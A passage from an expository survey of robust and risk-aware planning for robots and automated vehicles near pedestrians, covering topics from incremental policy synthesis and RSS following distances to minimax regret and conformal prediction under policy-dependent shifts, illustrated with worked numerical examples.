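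Another approach is to use the fact that a model has separate parts. If two pedestrians cross independently, each with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, then both cross with a probability between 0.01 and 0.09. A model with a separate interval for each joint outcome would allow a 0.09 chance that both cross alongside a 0.27 chance that only the first does. This combination is impossible, because a 0.09 chance that both cross means that each crosses with probability 0.3, so the chance that only the first does is 0.21. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) uses such structure to find exact solutions, and offers looser approximations that are easier to compute.

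Limiting the policy's memory makes the search finite-dimensional, but can lower the guaranteed value. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, and the agent does not know which is which. It chooses at every second step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best memoryless policy tosses a coin each time and guarantees a value of about 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin once and remembers the outcome guarantees about 4.29. A little memory is enough here, but in general, failing to find a policy that works with little memory does not rule out one that works with more.

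A bounded horizon ignores everything after H steps. If rewards are at most 1 per step and discounted by a factor γ, this changes the total by at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). Keeping this error below 0.01 takes 66 steps if γ is 0.9, but 917 if it is 0.99.

A guaranteed probability of reaching a target by a deadline also holds without the deadline, though it may be far below the probability of ever reaching the target. A robot that gets through a busy doorway with probability 0.01 at each step is certain to get through eventually, but has only a 0.63 probability of doing so within 100 steps. A deadline also removes the jump in the probability of success when the chance at each step falls to zero. If the robot's chance at each step is 0.0001, its probability of getting through within 100 steps is about 0.01, close to the 0 it would be if the robot had no chance. A safety guarantee with a deadline does not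 hold beyond it, so a robot guaranteed not to collide in the first 100 steps may still collide at the next.

### Adding pedestrians one at a time

*Incremental Control Synthesis in Probabilistic Environments with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ulusoy, Wongpiromsarn and Belta, 2012) reduced the computation needed to model several pedestrians by starting with only one. The method relies on verifying policies, which takes less computation than finding them because a fixed policy leaves a Markov chain with no choices. It was tested on a car that had to cross five cells without hitting any of five pedestrians, each of whom followed a known Markov chain.

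1. Find the best policy for the car and the pedestrians included so far.
2. Compute the policy's probability of success against all five pedestrians, and keep the policy if it is the best yet.
3. Delete actions that look too poor to be useful, then add another pedestrian.

In this task, an extra pedestrian can cause a collision but cannot help the car. The value from the first step is therefore an upper bound on the best value a policy can achieve against all five pedestrians, and the value from the second step is a lower bound. The designer can stop as soon as the upper bound falls below the threshold or the lower bound reaches it.

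| Pedestrians included | Success against all five | 
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.463 |
| 2 | 0.566 |
| 3 | 0.627 |
| 4 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.800 |

The method found the best policy in 4.44 seconds, compared with 6.75 seconds for solving the whole problem at once. The largest model it used for synthesis had 266 states instead of 1,004. With a threshold of 0.65, it stopped after four pedestrians and 3.63 seconds, and needed at most 99 states for synthesis. The first policy was ready after 1.25 seconds but failed more than half the time. Leaving out only the last pedestrian raised the probability of failure from 0.2 to 0.333.

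How much this saves depends on how many of the other agents can only hinder the task. Any that could help the agent complete it, such as a person the robot has to meet, must be in the model from the first round. If nearly all of them could help, Ulusoy and colleagues expect little gain.

The deletion rule can also remove actions that a good policy needs. It removes an action if the probability of success after taking it is below the threshold or, when there is no threshold, below the best value found so far. But even a good policy may reach a bad state by chance. Suppose the car enters an easy state with probability 0.7, where it is sure to succeed, and a hard state with probability 0.3, where it can succeed half the time. Its total probability of success is 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. With a threshold of 0.8, the rule deletes every action in the hard state, which lowers the total to 0.7, and the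 method wrongly reports that no policy meets the threshold. Any policy the method does return is still valid, because the second step checks it against everyone. In the published test, the incremental method and the full calculation both achieved 0.8.

Wongpiromsarn, Ulusoy and colleagues (2012), in *Incremental Temporal Logic Synthesis of Control Policies for Robots*, also add pedestrians one at a time, but reuse parts of the model from the previous round. They first solved a crossing with all five pedestrians at once, using three standard techniques that took 172, 194 and 236 seconds. Building the combined model took 156 seconds each time, while computing the probabilities took between 2 and 31, so a faster solver would have saved little. Reusing the model avoids some of the slowest work. They report that their incremental method found both a reasonable policy and the best one sooner than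 existing approaches.

Both methods assume that the pedestrians' Markov chains are known and independent, so they deal with the number of pedestrians but not uncertainty about how each one behaves. The upper and lower bounds would also hold for worst-case values, provided that extra pedestrians can cause failures but never prevent them. The second step would then have to find the worst model for all the pedestrians together. If their unknown probabilities are linked across states, this is the evaluation problem that is NP-hard in general.

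## What can be done when the worst case is too cautious?

At the nine-cell crossing, the car's worst-case success probability was as high as 0.9033 because the two chains allowed the pedestrian only two kinds of behaviour. The worst-case value can fall to 0 if the model allows people to do anything physically possible. Suppose a slow robot has to cross six metres of floor, and a person who can walk at 1.5 metres per second in any direction is standing halfway along its path. The person can reach any point on the path within two seconds, so every route has a worst-case value of 0. Standing still also has a value of 0, because the robot never arrives. All policies are then equally good by the max-min criterion, so the robot has no reason to move.

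A separate safety requirement may make standing still the only acceptable policy. Sometimes even that fails, since a person can walk into a stationary robot. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a motorway. Nothing the car does can rule out a collision, and it can avoid such situations only by staying in the car park.

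### Robots that freeze

Roboticists call a related failure the freezing robot problem. In a dense crowd, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a thesis on the problem, points out that a feasible path usually exists.

One cause of excessive caution is that uncertainty grows with time. The further ahead the planner looks, the larger the area each person might occupy, until these areas cover the whole floor. *Proactive Local-Minima-Free Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a four-second prediction horizon as a compromise, because a longer one can make the robot freeze and a shorter one may leave it too little time to react.

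*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone is going, unless it also models how people cooperate. For example, if a row of people fills a corridor and walks towards the robot, their current paths leave no gap, but they would probably make room for it.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a model of cooperation in a university cafeteria in the early 2010s (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*). Their planner predicts each person's path separately, then lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two people, or a person and the robot, come too close. The robot follows its own path in the most probable combination, in which people often step aside.

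Over about three months, the robot completed 488 six-metre trips through lunchtime crowds. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner, which performed about as well as a person driving the robot by remote control. The planner without cooperation was not a max-min policy, so the trial does not measure how much planning for the worst case reduces performance. A member of the team stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how the crowd behaved.

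Cooperation depends on people noticing the robot. Diners hardly saw the first version in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, so the researchers gave it arms, a head and a sun hat.

Some robots freeze because their planners look for a fixed path that is safe whatever happens, although the robot could change course later. *HumanHalo* (Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2025) avoids this for a drone flying near people. The software computes every position the drone could reach and every position the person's body could reach, given limits on human speed and acceleration. It forbids an action only if the drone would then have no reachable position outside the person's reach, whereas a stricter planner would forbid any overlap between the two sets of positions.

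This method is less cautious but still accounts for every human movement within the limits. However, its safety guarantee assumes that the drone's model and observations are exact and that a safe action will still exist at the next step. If no safe action exists, the software relaxes the constraint and moves the drone away from the person, but this no longer guarantees safety.

### Assuming less than the worst

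If reacting later is not enough, the designer can assume that some behaviours won't occur and remove them from the model set. The agent may also be able to narrow the set during the run by observing people, but the designer's assumption applies from the start.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the company Mobileye, is built on such assumptions. Its rule for following another car sets a minimum distance of

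d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a during the response time and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B from the start. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

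Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is one second, a is 3 m/s² and b is 4 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 metres and reaches 23 m/s. It then needs 23²/8 = 66.1 metres to stop, for a total of 87.6 metres. If the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², it can stop in as little as 20²/16 = 25 metres, so the safe distance is 87.6 − 25 = 62.6 metres. The table also shows how many five-metre cars per hour could use a lane if they all kept the safe distance.

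| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe distance | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 54.3 m | 1,210 |
| 8 m/s² | 62.6 m | 1,060 |
| No limit | 87.6 m | 780 |

If the rear car assumes no limit on how hard the front car can brake, it has to treat the front car as if it were already standing still. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) says that such a car would be safe but not very useful, because it would slow traffic and annoy other drivers.

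The proof that the rule prevents rear-end collisions is short. Before the rear car can hit the front car, the distance between them must fall to d. From that moment, the rule limits the rear car's acceleration during the response time and then requires it to brake at b or harder, and the formula ensures that it stops in time. The car can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, so the computation grows linearly with the number of cars, rather than exponentially as in a combined model.

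### Who answers for a broken assumption?

Suppose the designer assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², but it brakes at 8. At a distance of 54.3 metres, the rear car is 8.3 metres short of the safe distance. If the rear car accelerates as hard during the response time, and then brakes as gently, as the rule allows, it hits the stationary front car at about 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. If it holds its speed during the response time instead, it needs 70 metres to stop and has 79.3 available. The pessimistic assumptions about the rear car can therefore compensate for an optimistic one about the front car, but the safety proof no longer applies.

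RSS assigns responsibility to a car that fails to respond as the rules require. Here the rear car responded correctly. The front driver may have done nothing wrong either, for instance if a child ran into the road. In that case, the accident results from the decision to assume 6 m/s² instead of 8, and the people who made that decision should have to justify it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set these values, because they determine what every driver may assume about others. They base this on the legal duty of care, which requires reasonable care rather than protection against everything conceivable. A public decision is easier to challenge than a manufacturer's private one, but if it is wrong, the people at risk still bear the consequences.

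The engineering association IEEE (2022) has issued a standard, IEEE 2846, with a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers of automated vehicles must consider. Its working group states that the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. The group has since written a guide, IEEE 3321-2024, to choosing and validating the values used in these assumptions.

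Traffic records can show how often road users exceed a proposed limit. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives such limits for four traffic scenarios. If at least 99 per cent of drivers keep within the limits, and a policy succeeds with probability at least 0.95 against each of those drivers, its probability of success is at least 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. The 99 per cent estimate must come from data on the roads where the car will drive.

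### Other ways to choose a policy

The designer can keep the same model set but compare policies differently. Suppose a robot has to get past a person before a deadline. The person may give way, be distracted or deliberately block the robot. The table gives invented probabilities of success for four policies.

| Policy | Gives way | Distracted | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still until the way is clear | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
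| Take a detour | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Edge forward | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Go straight ahead | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

No policy comes close to a worst-case threshold of 0.9. The max-min value is 0.30, which the robot can achieve by standing still or taking the detour. There are several alternatives to the max-min criterion.

- **Average over a belief.** If the designer believes that 70 per cent of people give way, 20 per cent are distracted and 10 per cent block, going straight ahead has the best average, at 0.79.
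- **Minimax regret.** The designer minimises the largest regret, here the shortfall from the best policy for the type of person the robot meets. Edging forward is best, because it never falls short by more than 0.14.
- **Conditional value at risk.** This is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. Under the same belief, the worst 30 per cent of cases for every policy are the people who block and the people who are distracted. For edging forward, the average over these cases is (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.60)/0.3 = 0.47, the highest of the four.
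- **Best effort.** One policy dominates another if it is at least as good for every type and better for at least one. A best-effort policy is one that no other policy dominates. The detour dominates standing still, and the other three policies are all best-effort.

| Policy | Worst case | Average | Largest regret | Average of worst 30% | Best-effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 | No |
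| Detour | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.37 | Yes |
| Edge forward | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.47 | Yes |
| Go straight ahead | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.33 | Yes |

Conditional value at risk is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases, so it lies between the worst case and the overall average. In this example, it equals the worst case when the share is 10 per cent and the overall average when the share is 100 per cent. The detour is best for shares below 15 per cent, edging forward for shares between 15 and about 59 per cent, and going straight ahead for larger shares. The designer therefore has to justify the share as well as the belief.

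A more cautious risk setting cannot make up for a poor model of people. In an experiment with five people, *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2020) compared two risk settings for a robot. When the robot's predictions ignored how people would respond to it, the robot was unsafe at one setting and too conservative at the other. When its predictions accounted for its own plans, the more cautious setting gave the best average performance of the four combinations. The experiment did not test intermediate settings, which might have narrowed the difference.

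### Regret and its computation

Minimax regret is less cautious than max-min because it gives little weight to situations where no policy does well. Against a person who blocks, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.30, and edging forward falls only 0.10 short of that. Under max-min, the comparison between policies depends only on this type of person.

However, regret depends on which policies are available, so adding an option that the designer would never use can change the decision. Suppose the robot could also call a human operator, which succeeds with probability 0.80 against a person who blocks but only 0.10 against the other two types. Calling the operator has the largest maximum regret, 0.89, so the designer would reject it. But adding it raises the maximum regret of edging forward to 0.60 and that of the detour to only 0.50, so the detour is now the best choice.

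*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) computes regret by working backwards. At each step, it measures how much worse the chosen action is than the best one, assuming ideal behaviour afterwards. For a known model, these losses add up to the policy's total regret. When the model is uncertain, the method uses whichever model makes the loss largest at each step.

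Rigter and colleagues state that this gives the exact minimax regret if the uncertainty is independent between states and actions, but a small example shows that it can overestimate the regret. A robot can take an outside route in 5 minutes or enter a lobby. From the lobby, it can use a ramp, which takes 10 minutes, or a lift, which takes either 0 or 20 minutes. One possible policy is to enter the lobby and use the ramp.

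- If the lift takes 0 minutes, the best possible time is 0 and the regret is 10.
- If the lift takes 20 minutes, the best possible time is 5 and the regret is 5.

The largest regret is therefore 10. But the step-by-step method gives 15, because it adds a loss of 5 for entering the lobby, as if the lift were slow, to a loss of 10 for taking the ramp, as if the lift were fast, even though the lift's time is the only unknown. This is still a valid upper bound on the regret, but it may lead the designer to choose a different policy.

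When uncertainties are linked, Rigter and colleagues get closer bounds by holding the worst-case model fixed for several steps at a time, which takes more computation. They tested this on medical treatment, disaster rescue and an underwater glider under 12 hourly forecasts of ocean currents. Their policies generally had much lower maximum regret than the max-min policy or the best policy for an averaged model. This comparison favours their method, since the other two do not try to minimise regret.

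### Breaking ties without losing the guarantee

Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, combine best effort with the max-min criterion. They look for a policy that has the highest worst-case value and that no other policy dominates. In the table, this policy is the detour. They prove that such a policy always exists when nature's choices in different states are independent.

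A best-effort policy is useful when every policy has a worst-case value of 0, as with the robot that had no reason to move. One of the paper's examples works like a choice between two doors. At each step, the first door opens with an unknown probability x between 0 and 0.5, and the second opens with probability 2x. If x is 0, neither door ever opens, so all policies are equally good in the worst case. But the second door is better for every other x, so a best-effort policy always tries the second door.

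The algorithm first finds all the policies with the highest worst-case value, then keeps those among them with the highest best-case value. If only one remains, it must be best-effort, because any policy that dominated it would also have been kept. If several remain, the algorithm compares how quickly their values change as the model moves away from the worst case or the best case.

Abate and colleagues tested the method on grids where a robot may slip. For each direction, the robot could choose between an action with a known probability of slipping and one whose probability was at most that high and possibly lower. The two actions tie in the worst case, and the standard program, PRISM, tended to keep whichever was listed first in its input. On a grid of 10,000 states, it chose the possibly safer action in 21 per cent of states when that action was listed second and in 85 per cent when it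 was listed first. The new method chose it in every state, and the computing time rose only from about 50 seconds to 55. The researchers built a tie into every choice, so the test does not show how often ties occur in real problems.

Breaking ties among the max-min policies cannot make a robot much less cautious if they are all poor. Edging forward has a far better average value than the detour, but the method rejects it because its worst-case value is 0.10 lower.

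### Is the worst case worth defending?

The main argument for using the worst case is that it needs no probabilities for the different types of people, while the average depends heavily on them. If the belief in the example changes to 50 per cent giving way, 30 per cent distracted and 20 per cent blocking, edging forward and going straight ahead both average 0.645, and edging forward is better if the belief is any more pessimistic. A designer who has never measured these shares has little reason to prefer either policy based on its average.

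A worst-case guarantee is also easy to state. Rigter and colleagues favour fixed policies that are robust to the worst case in fields such as medicine, where regulators must examine a policy before anyone uses it.

But choosing which types of people to include in the set is also a judgement about probability, only a cruder one. If the designer leaves out people who block, edging forward becomes the max-min policy, with a value of 0.60. If the designer also leaves out distracted people, going straight ahead is best, with a value of 0.99. Only this last value meets the threshold of 0.9, and it depends on treating distracted people as impossible. By contrast, if people who block stay in the set, they determine the max-min value however rare they are.

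Planning for the worst case is easiest to defend when physical facts or traffic records justify the limits of the set and some policy still meets the threshold. If no policy does, the designer can allow a small loss in the worst case and choose the best policy within that limit, an extension that Abate and colleagues plan to study. In the example, accepting a worst-case value of 0.20 instead of 0.30 permits edging forward, which raises the probability of success from 0.50 to 0.85 with people who give way and from 0.40 to 0.60 with people who are distracted. If the extra failures in the worst case are late arrivals, the exchange is probably a good one, but if they are collisions, a separate safety threshold should rule it out.

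## Can the agent learn about people who react to it?

A designer who narrows the set of models in advance has to guess how the people the robot meets will behave. The robot can also watch each person and adjust its predictions during the run. For example, it can nudge a person to find out which of several fixed types they are, but this works only if one of the listed types is right. If the robot's model may be wrong altogether, it can instead track how much to trust that model.

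### Trust in the model

The noisily rational model of a person makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β Q), where β usually stands for how rational the person is. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead treats β as a measure of how much to trust the model, because someone can look irrational to the robot when the model is at fault. For example, they may be walking round a puddle that is missing from the robot's map. The robot re-estimates β after every observation.

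Suppose a person can walk straight, step left or step right, and walking straight is worth one unit more than either sidestep in the robot's model. The robot considers two values of β.

| | Straight on | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2.9 (the model is reliable) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| β = 0.03 (the model is nearly useless) | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The robot starts with a trust of 0.9, meaning that it gives the higher β a probability of 0.9. If the person steps left, Bayes' rule lowers this to

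(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.33) = 0.045 / 0.078 = 0.58.

A second step to the left lowers it to 0.17. The predicted probability that the next step is also to the left rises from 0.08 to 0.17 and then to 0.28. Over several steps, the person's predicted position spreads across a wider area, so the robot has to stay further away to keep the risk of a collision low.

Trust recovers more slowly than it falls. After those two steps to the left, the person would have to walk straight ahead four times before trust rose above 0.9 again.

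After a long run of ordinary behaviour, trust can fall too slowly. After twenty steps straight on, it would take twelve sidesteps to bring trust below one half. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by moving the belief slightly back towards an even split between observations, so that old evidence gradually loses weight. If the robot moved its belief a tenth of the way each time, two sidesteps in a row would always bring trust down to 0.28 or lower.

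### A quadcopter among recorded walkers

Fisac and colleagues applied the method to a small quadcopter crossing a room where a person was walking. The robot modelled people as taking the shortest way to a known goal, and its belief covered about ten values of β. The software used this belief to calculate where the person might be at each future moment, and rejected any point on the quadcopter's path where the probability of a collision was above 1 per cent. It used a worst case instead of probabilities for the quadcopter's own motion, allowing for the furthest it could stray from its planned path, which the researchers had calculated in advance.

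The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive method with two versions that kept β fixed at 0.05 or 10.

- When the robot knew the person's goal and the way was clear, all three did about equally well.
- When people walked round a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the adaptive version generally kept further away from them than the other two and still arrived sooner.
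- When people walked to a goal that the robot did not know about, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster.

The two fixed values were extremes, so the comparison does not show whether adapting β is better than fixing it at a moderate value. The people in the recordings also could not react to the quadcopter.

### Faster and wider predictions

Low trust in this model does not make the agent plan for the worst case. When β is close to 0, the modelled person moves almost at random, and random steps tend to cancel out. A person walking steadily towards something on the left could easily take ten steps to the left in a row, but the model gives this a probability of 0.33¹⁰, or about one in 65,000, which is far too small to affect a plan with a 1 per cent threshold.

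Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, allow for a wider range of actions by a human driver when trust in the predictions is low. They then find every position the driver could reach with actions in that range. The predictions come from Trajectron++, a neural network that gives a most likely steering rate and acceleration for each moment, with a spread around them. At the lowest level of trust, they use a spread 5.8 times as wide as the network's.

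Nakamura and Bansal trained a second neural network in advance to approximate the reachable positions for a family of ranges, because recalculating them whenever the range changed would be too slow for a moving car. Checking for a collision then took 0.0037 seconds on average.

The method was tested on two unusual scenes from a public driving dataset, with a simulated car approaching at 21 m/s. The table shows how far the car was from the stop line when it detected the danger.

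| Scene | Trust updated | Predictions always trusted |
|---|---|---|
| A driver makes a U-turn from the far lane | 52.5 m | 10.5 m |
| A driver fails to wait at a stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.8 m |

With updating, the car had about two seconds' more warning and stopped safely, braking at less than 5 m/s². Without it, the car hit the other vehicle in both scenes despite braking at 10 m/s².

The researchers set the lowest level of trust by hand to make the car safe in these two scenes without being too cautious, so the results do not show how well the setting would work elsewhere or how often the car would brake unnecessarily. To keep the reachable positions from covering too much of the road, the method considers only the central 7.5 per cent of the probability for each action, so these positions are not a full worst case. Even at the lowest level of trust, the resulting range contains only about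 41 per cent of the network's original distribution.

Computing time limits how many people a robot can follow indoors. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui et al., 2026) simulates 8,192 possible futures for each person in parallel on a graphics processor. Each simulation starts by drawing a goal and a value of β from the current belief. Predicting ten steps ahead for one person took 0.008 seconds.

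Lu and colleagues report that their code on a graphics processor ran 300 times as fast as plain Python code on an ordinary processor, which took 2.5 seconds. Compiled code on the ordinary processor took 0.23 seconds, so the graphics processor itself accounts for a factor of about 29. Speed matters because a robot and a person walking towards each other can close a gap of six metres in 2.5 seconds.

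In trials, the robot moved among up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. With five people and 21 possible goals, it made 11 predictions per second and averaged 0.7 m/s. At first it was too cautious, because the predicted positions filled most of the free floor. The researchers fixed this by excluding fast movement from the predictions for anyone the camera classified as standing still. They also saw some near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to people not behaving as the model assumed.

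### When the update is wrong or late

A limit of 1 per cent on the probability of a collision now applies only on average over the robot's belief. At a trust of 0.9, the robot in the example assigns a probability of 0.08 to a step to the left. If the person is unpredictable, the true probability is 0.33, so the robot underestimates it by a factor of about four. The limit also gives little assurance if no value of β describes the person, for example if the person runs and the model includes only walking.

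Even a correct update takes time. Trust fell below one half only after two surprising steps. A robot that observes the person twice a second and moves at 1 m/s travels a metre in that time, and it still has to replan and brake.

The calculation by Fisac and colleagues is also slightly optimistic, because it uses the highest risk at any single moment in place of the risk over the whole path. If a path has ten moments with a 1 per cent risk each, the method gives 1 per cent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent. Fisac and colleagues expect frequent replanning to reduce the danger but do not calculate by how much.

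A robot can use its belief without losing a worst-case guarantee if it uses the belief only to choose among actions that permissive synthesis has already allowed. A mistaken belief can then slow the robot down but cannot push the probability of success below the threshold. However, the robot must stay as cautious as the worst case requires, even when the person seems predictable.

### When the data depend on the policy

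Fisac and colleagues assume that people do not react to the robot, but Lu and colleagues often saw people adjust their movements to it. Such reactions are a problem for any method that learns from records, because the records show only how people behaved under the policy the robot was following at the time.

Suppose engineers record pedestrians crossing calmly in front of a car that always brakes early. These data don't show that the car can safely brake later, because some pedestrians may then wait and others may run. Collecting more data with the early-braking policy does not help. With no observations of late braking, the confidence interval for the probability of each reaction to it still runs from 0 to 1.

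Some changes in behaviour have causes outside the robot's control, such as heavier traffic. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) handle these changes by measuring a sign of them. They train a generative model to produce the prediction errors typical for each value of this sign, and add a margin for the model's inaccuracy. In ten simulated environments, the versions with this margin kept the other agents within the predicted regions at the target rate of 90 per cent. They leave other agents' reactions to the robot for future work. Reactions are harder to handle because the designer uses the data to choose a policy, and the new policy makes the data out of date.

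### How conformal prediction works

Several recent methods for this problem build on conformal prediction, which uses the past errors of any predictor to construct a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. For a robot that predicts people's paths and accepts a failure probability of α, it works as follows.

1. Record N people's walks and the path that the robot predicted for each.
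2. For each walk, find the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment.
3. Sort these N errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This error is the radius of the region.

With 99 walks and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the next person will stay within 0.8 metres of their predicted path with probability at least 0.9.

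The proof works by ranking the next person's error together with the 99 recorded ones. If all 100 walks come from the same source and their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 0.9.

The robot then plans a path that stays at least the required safe distance plus 0.8 metres away from the person's predicted position at every moment. If such a path exists, it is safe for every movement within the region, so it is safe with probability at least 0.9.

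The method needs no model of why people walk as they do, and it works even with a poor predictor, although the radius is then larger. However, it needs at least nine walks to give a finite radius for α = 0.1. Its guarantee is an average over all the batches of walks that the engineers might have recorded, and an unlucky batch could give too small a radius. A stricter version uses a higher rank so that the engineers can be 95 per cent sure that the radius from their batch is large enough. With 1,000 walks, it takes the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st.

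The condition that the order of the walks carries no information is called exchangeability. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that violations are common and that the regions may then contain the outcome less often than intended. If the first 99 people met a cautious robot and the next person meets a bold one, the last walk comes from a different source, so the argument about ranks fails.

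An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose people swerve less when the robot gives them more room, so that if the robot plans with a radius of r metres, the radius needed to contain 90 per cent of walks is 1 − 0.25r metres. Engineers start with a very cautious radius of 2 metres and find that 0.5 metres would have been enough, which is true only under the 2-metre policy. When they switch to 0.5 metres, the robot passes closer, people swerve more, and the radius needed rises to about 0.88 metres.

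### A margin for each change of policy

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, keep the guarantee by adding a margin whenever the policy changes. The robot follows one policy for many runs, the engineers measure the radius q that those runs needed, and the next radius r′ has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where r is the current radius. The last term is the most that the change of policy could add to the prediction error. The number κ is the product of two sensitivities, namely how much the robot's plan changes when the radius changes, and how much people's paths change when the plan does. If κ is 0.3, changing the radius by one metre moves people's paths by at most 0.3 metres.

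If q is smaller than r, the smallest radius that satisfies the condition is

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ),

which is a weighted average of the measured radius and the current one. If q is larger than r, the answer is (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which requires κ to be below 1.

The table compares this rule with adopting the measured radius each time. It uses the invented example, with κ = 0.3 and enough runs to measure q exactly. All figures are in metres.

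| Round | Measured radius adopted: used | Needed | Margin added: used | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both approaches end up with a radius near 0.8 metres. The radius is large enough in every round with the margin, but too small in rounds 1 and 3 without it.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions.

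- **A safe start.** The engineers must know a radius that makes the first policy safe.
- **A feasible plan.** The robot must be able to find a path that avoids the whole region in every round.
- **Gradual reactions.** A small change in the robot's plan may change a person's path only slightly. This can fail when people make either-or decisions, because a slightly slower car may cause a pedestrian to cross instead of waiting.
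- **Gradual planning.** A small change in the radius may change the robot's plan only slightly. This can fail if the best route switches from one side of a person to the other.

The last assumption is necessary only for the quick formula. The robot can instead compute the plan for different values of r′ and use the actual change in the plan to calculate the margin. This takes longer because the robot has to solve the planning problem many times.

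Each update is possible if κ is below 1, but the radius may not settle. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that it settles if κ is below 1/3 and the measurements become exact. Apart from measurement error, each round multiplies the distance from the final radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is 0.86 for κ = 0.3 but 3 for κ = 0.6. If each measurement may be wrong by up to 1 centimetre, the final radius may be wrong by up to 1/(1 − 3κ) centimetres, or 10 centimetres for κ = 0.3.

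Finding a value for κ is difficult. The theoretical bound on how much people's paths can change grows exponentially with the length of the run, so it soon becomes too large to be useful. The proposed solution is to estimate the sensitivities from data, which makes the guarantee slightly less certain.

### Simulated pedestrians and quadcopters

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated car and a pedestrian who moved away from it. They deliberately left this reaction out of the car's predictor. Each round had 1,000 runs, and they aimed to contain 90 per cent of the pedestrian's paths.

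With the margin, the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres and the region contained the target share of paths throughout. When the researchers used the measured radius without a margin, the share of paths inside the region fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius settled. When they calibrated only once, the radius was about 0.54 metres and almost no paths stayed within the region. The safety guarantee depends on paths staying within the region, although a path that leaves it does not necessarily lead to a collision.

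The guarantee's 95 per cent confidence applied to each round separately. Over 20 rounds, the union bound allows a total failure probability of 20 × 0.05 = 1, so it guarantees nothing about the whole series. Designers can fix this by allowing each round a failure probability of 0.0025. With 1,000 runs, this only means using the 955th smallest error instead of the 939th.

In the other test, one quadcopter flew among five others. The engineers' first measurement was 1.31 metres, and with κ = 0.6 the rule reduced the radius from 8 metres to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. After five rounds, the radius had settled at about 1 metre, even though κ was too high for the proof of convergence to apply.

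The robot made more progress towards its goal with this method than with the alternatives, but the test could not show that the method was safer. No method caused a collision, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

### Repeating until the behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also alternate between running a policy and recalibrating it, but their guarantee applies only once the behaviour has settled. Each new radius is a weighted average of the old one and the measured one, which prevents sudden changes. They prove that the process converges if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how much the other agents' behaviour changes with the radius, and the second is how much the calibrated radius changes with their behaviour.

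The simulated vehicles crossed a circular area. Only one vehicle used calibrated regions in the tests with two, but all of them did in the tests with three. A miss means a vehicle was outside its predicted region, and a trip succeeds if the vehicle arrives within 30 seconds without a collision.

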